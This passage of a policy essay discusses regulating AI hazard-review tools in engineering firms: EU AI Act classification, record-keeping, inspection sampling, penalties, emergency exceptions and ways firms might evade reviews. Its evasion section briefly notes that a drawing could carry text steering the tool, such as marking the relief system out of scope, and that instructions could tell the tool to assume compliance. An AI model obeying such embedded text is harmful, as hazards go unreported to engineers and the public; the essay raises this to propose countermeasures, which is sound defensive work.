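The other route is a list of sensitive uses. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard says it includes safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. A tool that reviews maintenance at a gas supplier might qualify, but one that reviews a hotel atrium would not. Cuatrecasas' *Draft guidelines on high-risk AI systems* (2026) summarises the European Commission's draft interpretation from May, under which the system must directly protect the infrastructure's physical integrity, and a system that only informs doesn't count. Even the gas supplier's tool is therefore doubtful, because a supplier could argue that a list of findings is only information.

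If a tool does fall under this route, having an engineer make the final decision won't exempt it. The Act exempts AI that merely improves the result of finished human work, but under the draft the AI may refine that result but not reverse it. A finding that sends the engineer back to a single hanger rod reverses the result, even though reviewing a completed design sounds like improving it. The draft isn't binding, and the European Commission says it may update the examples over time, so it could settle the question by adding a design-review tool.

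For a high-risk tool, Article 14 would matter most. It requires suppliers to design the system so that the people overseeing it can remain aware of automation bias, particularly when the system gives information or recommendations for human decisions, as a reviewing tool does. But awareness is a weak remedy, since Skitka told her students that their aid made mistakes and they still followed most of its wrong instructions.

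The July regulation postponed these requirements to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products, because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. Tools already on the market by those dates can stay as they are until their design changes significantly. A supplier that replaces its model every few months may not keep that exemption for long. A legislature considering a mandate for engineers could learn from the delay and publish the test designs before it sets a starting date.

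### What the firm records

An inspector needs much the same record as a court, including the tool's version, its inputs and findings, and each response with its reasons. For each run, the tool in *Who Analyses the Analyser?* records which model it used, the model's settings and a hash of the system description. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes whenever the file does. The tool also logs the time and length of every request to the model.

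By default, though, it stores only hashes of the requests and answers, which protects confidential designs. An inspector could use a hash to confirm that a drawing is the one the tool read, but could not recover a drawing that the firm has lost. A mandate should require firms to keep the files themselves for as long as the structure or process exists. The AI Act's minimum for keeping logs from high-risk systems is six months, which is far too short for a building.

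Time spent on each finding is the most contentious item. The software records when an engineer opens and closes a finding, but the engineer may think about it away from the screen or leave the window open over lunch. The times are worth keeping as a guide to which answers to read first. A legal minimum would be useless, because under a rule of five minutes per finding, many engineers would just wait five minutes before filing their answers.

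### Permit, licence or internal gate

A permit office can refuse an application that arrives without a review. This takes little effort and catches a missing review before construction starts. It would have missed the change to the hanger rods unless later changes to load-bearing parts also had to go back to the permit office.

Licensing boards can act against an engineer personally, so engineers take them seriously. But boards usually act in response to a complaint, often after an accident. They also have no authority over many of the engineers involved, because most American states let engineers work on their employer's own plant or products without a licence. The engineers who fitted the valves at Williams may well not have needed a licence.

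An internal gate covers the small changes that permits and boards miss. The firm's own software would refuse to issue a work order until every serious finding had a response. It would check only that a response exists, so an engineer could still overrule a false alarm without asking permission. The gate's weakness is that the firm controls it. It is still the best of these options for a plant that changes something every day, provided that someone outside the firm reviews what goes through it.

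### Who inspects, and what they punish

Requiring auditors to be independent isn't enough. New York's law required this of employers' auditors, and the Comptroller still found possible problems at about half of the 32 companies. Employers choose and pay their auditors, so an auditor who finds too much risks losing the client. If private assessors inspect risk reviews, the regulator should at least decide which assessor inspects each firm and recheck a sample of the assessors' work.

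Public inspectors would cost relatively little. Nuclear inspectors spend about six hours on each maintenance case, so reviewing 20 cases at one firm would take 120 hours. To visit 1,000 firms once every five years, a regulator would need 24,000 hours a year, or about 20 inspectors who each spend 1,200 hours a year on inspections. The inspectors would have to be engineers, and recruiting them would probably be harder than funding them.

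The rule should punish conduct that a firm can control. Clear breaches include running no review, running it after the decision, leaving out relevant drawings, deleting a run, and filing an answer that nobody thought about. Missing a hazard shouldn't breach the review rule if the firm ran the review honestly. Overruling a finding shouldn't breach it either if the firm's reason is one that another engineer can test, even if that reason proves wrong.

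A clean report should also not excuse a breach of any other safety law. In October, New York's department proposed a rule that firms can't escape its consumer laws by blaming technology. National Law Review describes a Connecticut law, effective from October 2027, under which using a hiring tool is no defence to a discrimination claim, although evidence of testing for bias can count. Engineers could fairly ask for similarly limited protection.

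The penalty needed to deter firms from skipping reviews depends on how often inspectors visit and how likely they are to notice. If reviews cost a firm $200,000 a year and it expects a visit every five years, skipping them saves $1 million between visits. If an inspector has a 50% chance of noticing, the penalty must exceed $2 million to make skipping unprofitable on average. A regulator can instead scale penalties to the danger, as the NRC does for poor maintenance assessments, or make the firm pay for an outside assessor until its reviews improve. Smaller firms would probably fear the assessor more than a fine they can contest for years.

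Firms also need a reason not to destroy evidence. In New York, the fine for breaking the rule on publishing audits is $500 to $1,500 a day, or at most $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation. Wright and colleagues point out that a discrimination case can cost much more, so an employer with a bad audit may prefer to break the rule. A plant with a file of badly answered findings has a similar incentive to delete it. Firms should therefore lose more by deleting the file than by keeping an honest record of a poor decision.

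### When the tool is down or the work can't wait

Automated review should not delay emergency work, such as stopping a leak of flammable liquid. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) doesn't let a risk assessment hold up urgent repairs, but a plant that omitted one may still have to do it after conditions return to normal, so that inspectors can judge how serious the lapse was.

An AI review could follow the same pattern. The engineer in charge writes a few lines on what could go wrong with the repair, a colleague agrees, and the work starts. The full review follows within, say, three days, while the repair is still easy to undo. If the firm misses that deadline, the repair loses its authorisation, because without an expiry date a temporary clamp can stay on the pipe for years.

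A supplier's outage needs a different rule, because the work usually isn't urgent. The firm could wait one working day, proceed with a human review, and run the tool when it is available again. The regulator should track how often each firm uses either exception. If emergencies make up 5 percent of changes at one plant and 40 percent at a similar plant, the regulator should ask why.

### How firms could get round it

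Most forms of evasion leave a trace if the records come from more than one place.

| Evasion | Where it shows | Countermeasure |
|---|---|---|
| Rerunning until a finding disappears | The supplier's log has more runs than the firm's file | Require answers to the findings of every run |
| Leaving out an awkward drawing | The tool's input list is shorter than the project's drawing list | The inspector reruns the review on the full set |
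| Instructing the tool to assume the answer | The instructions contain something like "connections meet the code" | Keep all instructions, and rerun without that one |
| Choosing a tool that reports little | Few findings on the regulator's test designs | Publish test results for each tool |
| Giving every finding the same answer | Answers contain no fact that wasn't in the finding | Ask the engineer to explain a sample |
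| Closing findings within seconds | Opening and closing times | Read the fastest answers first |
| Reviewing after the decision | Purchase orders are older than the review | Compare the file with purchasing records |

Managers may be tempted to rerun a review until it omits a hazard, because a language model's output varies between runs. If a tool reports a certain hazard in 80 percent of runs, a manager who runs it ten times has an 89 percent chance of getting at least one report without it. If every finding from every run needs an answer, rerunning only adds work. A rule could also require three runs, which would raise the chance of catching this hazard from 80 to 99 percent if the runs miss it independently. Reviewers would then have to answer the false alarms from all three runs.

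Automated reviews of the same system can produce very different results. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* reports three runs in which the tool had only general principles to follow and only the random seed changed. The runs averaged 143 unsafe control actions, with a standard deviation of 40. With the full set of rules, the average was 97 and the standard deviation about two, so detailed, fixed instructions would make an unusual run easier to notice. Results also depend on the model. On the same three systems, GPT-4o listed an average of 45 unsafe control actions and Claude Sonnet 4 listed 183. A longer list isn't necessarily better, but a firm that wanted a short one could choose its model accordingly.

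Leaving out a drawing may be an oversight, as it apparently was at Geismar. NRC inspectors now consider whether a plant formally tells the people who maintain its risk model about each modification or relies on informal contact. They could similarly check whether a project has a formal step for supplying drawings to the reviewing tool. A drawing could also contain text that steers the tool, such as a note that the relief system is outside the scope of review. Inspectors should therefore rerun some reviews on a different tool, using drawings taken directly from the project's archive.

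Identical answers are harder to judge, because ten findings about the same harmless valve deserve the same answer. Varied wording doesn't show that an engineer considered each finding, since a language model can word a worthless answer in ten different ways. It is more useful to check whether the answer contains a fact that wasn't in the finding. An engineer who writes "the existing safeguards are adequate" has only denied the finding, without adding such a fact.

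#### How many decisions to sample

An inspector can't read every review, but a random sample of 20 works well against a careless firm. If 50 of a plant's 500 reviews are shams, the sample has about an 88 percent chance of including at least one. If only ten are shams, the chance falls to about a third, and those ten are likely to be the ones where an honest answer would have delayed a project. The NRC tells its inspectors to concentrate on higher-risk work for a similar reason. A mixed sample makes sense, with some decisions chosen for their danger and others at random so that the firm can't predict them.

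#### Planting defects

Records can show that an engineer answered a finding, but not whether the engineer would have noticed a hazard that the tool missed. An inspector can test this by planting faults, as Stein suggests firms do, and checking whether the engineer notices them. Airports test X-ray screeners this way, using software that adds images of weapons to the scans of real bags and records whether the screener reacts.

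An inspector could weaken a connection in a design to test whether the tool has the right drawings and can read them. Deleting a true finding from the tool's report would test whether engineers still look for hazards themselves. At the Hyatt, for example, an inspector could have deleted the warning about the doubled load to see whether anyone added up the weights. Adding a false finding would test whether engineers accept whatever they read.

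A fault planted in a design as a test could end up being built. Someone outside the design team must hold a sealed list of the faults and have the power to stop the work, and each fault should be removed within days, before anyone orders materials. Engineers may also start to dismiss strange findings as probable tests, so they should get a prompt explanation at the end of every test.

One firm's score on planted faults would be too imprecise to justify a fine. If its engineers caught eight of ten, their true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 44 to 97 percent. Pooling 500 planted faults across 50 firms would measure the overall rate to within about four percentage points, which is precise enough to show a marked decline across an industry from one year to the next. A low score is a good reason to inspect a firm more closely, but using it to discipline individuals would give engineers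 a strong motive to warn one another about the tests.

#### Protecting people who report

New York's reliance on complaints to enforce its rules on hiring software was bound to work poorly, because an applicant who gets a rejection letter doesn't know which software read the application. Engineers are much better placed to complain, since somebody in the office usually knows if a manager ran the review tool seven times to get a favorable result. But that person may stay silent for fear of losing their job.

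In the United States, a worker punished for raising an ordinary workplace safety concern has 30 days to file a retaliation complaint with OSHA, while a nuclear worker has 180. A mandate should adopt the longer period, since retaliation often takes the form of a poor appraisal months later. It should also protect engineers who report their own rushed answers, because they have the best information and will otherwise keep quiet.

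The reporting channel also has to work. The Comptroller called New York's hotline and found it broken, and a regulator can test its own line the same way every few months. According to WilmerHale, a September settlement over delivery workers' pay requires the food delivery company DoorDash to pay $131.5 million and set up a monitoring system through which workers can send trip details directly to the city. Engineers could use a similar system to send a regulator a finding they believe a manager has suppressed.

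### Inspecting one firm

Suppose an inspector visits a chemical plant that made 500 changes last year and chooses 20 of them. Ten had an AI review, and the inspector picks six of those for their danger and four at random. Five are listed in the register as exempt, and three were emergencies. The inspector finds the last two by walking round the plant, pointing at equipment that looks new and asking for its file, because a sample drawn only from the register would miss any change that nobody registered.

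For each change, the inspector asks for the drawings from before and after, the tool's input list, a record of every run, the responses, the purchase order and the work order. The supplier separately provides its own log of runs.

| Change | What the records show | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Shut-off valve beside a heat exchanger | The tool warned that closing it cuts off the pressure relief. The answer, filed after 11 seconds, is "Operators will keep it open" | Sham. The purchase order says the valve is for taking the exchanger out of service |
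| Larger pump | The tool warned that the pipe could burst. The answer cites a calculation: 14 bar at most, in a pipe rated for 16 | Real review |
| Relocated level sensor | The file holds one run with no serious findings. The supplier's log lists seven runs | Breach. The inspector asks the supplier for the other six |
| Clamp on a leaking pipe | Emergency repair, reviewed three weeks later | Late, and the clamp is still there |
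| New gasket, listed as exempt because it matched the old one | The stores issued a different material | Wrong entry. The plant must check the material against the chemical |

The pump's file has the best of the five answers, and one of the shortest. The inspector can check the calculation, confirm that its file dates from the week of the review, and ask the engineer where the 14 bar comes from. An engineer who did the work will usually know or know where to look, but one who pasted an answer from a language model will probably have trouble explaining why the pump can't exceed that pressure when the outlet is shut.

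The strongest evidence that a review was real is a design that changed because of it. The inspector looks for a finding, a later revised drawing, a still later purchase order, and the part installed in the plant. A forger would have to alter records in several departments and install the part. If a plant received 300 serious findings in a year and none led to a change, either the tool is useless or staff are ignoring its findings. The regulator's test designs should help show which.

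The inspector then interviews the engineer who answered the heat exchanger finding in 11 seconds. The manager wanted to start the unit the next morning and had allowed one afternoon for 40 findings. The engineer should have refused, but the firm set the deadline, so the penalty for the sham answer goes mainly to the firm. Before heating the exchanger again, the firm must also fit a relief valve that nobody can shut off.
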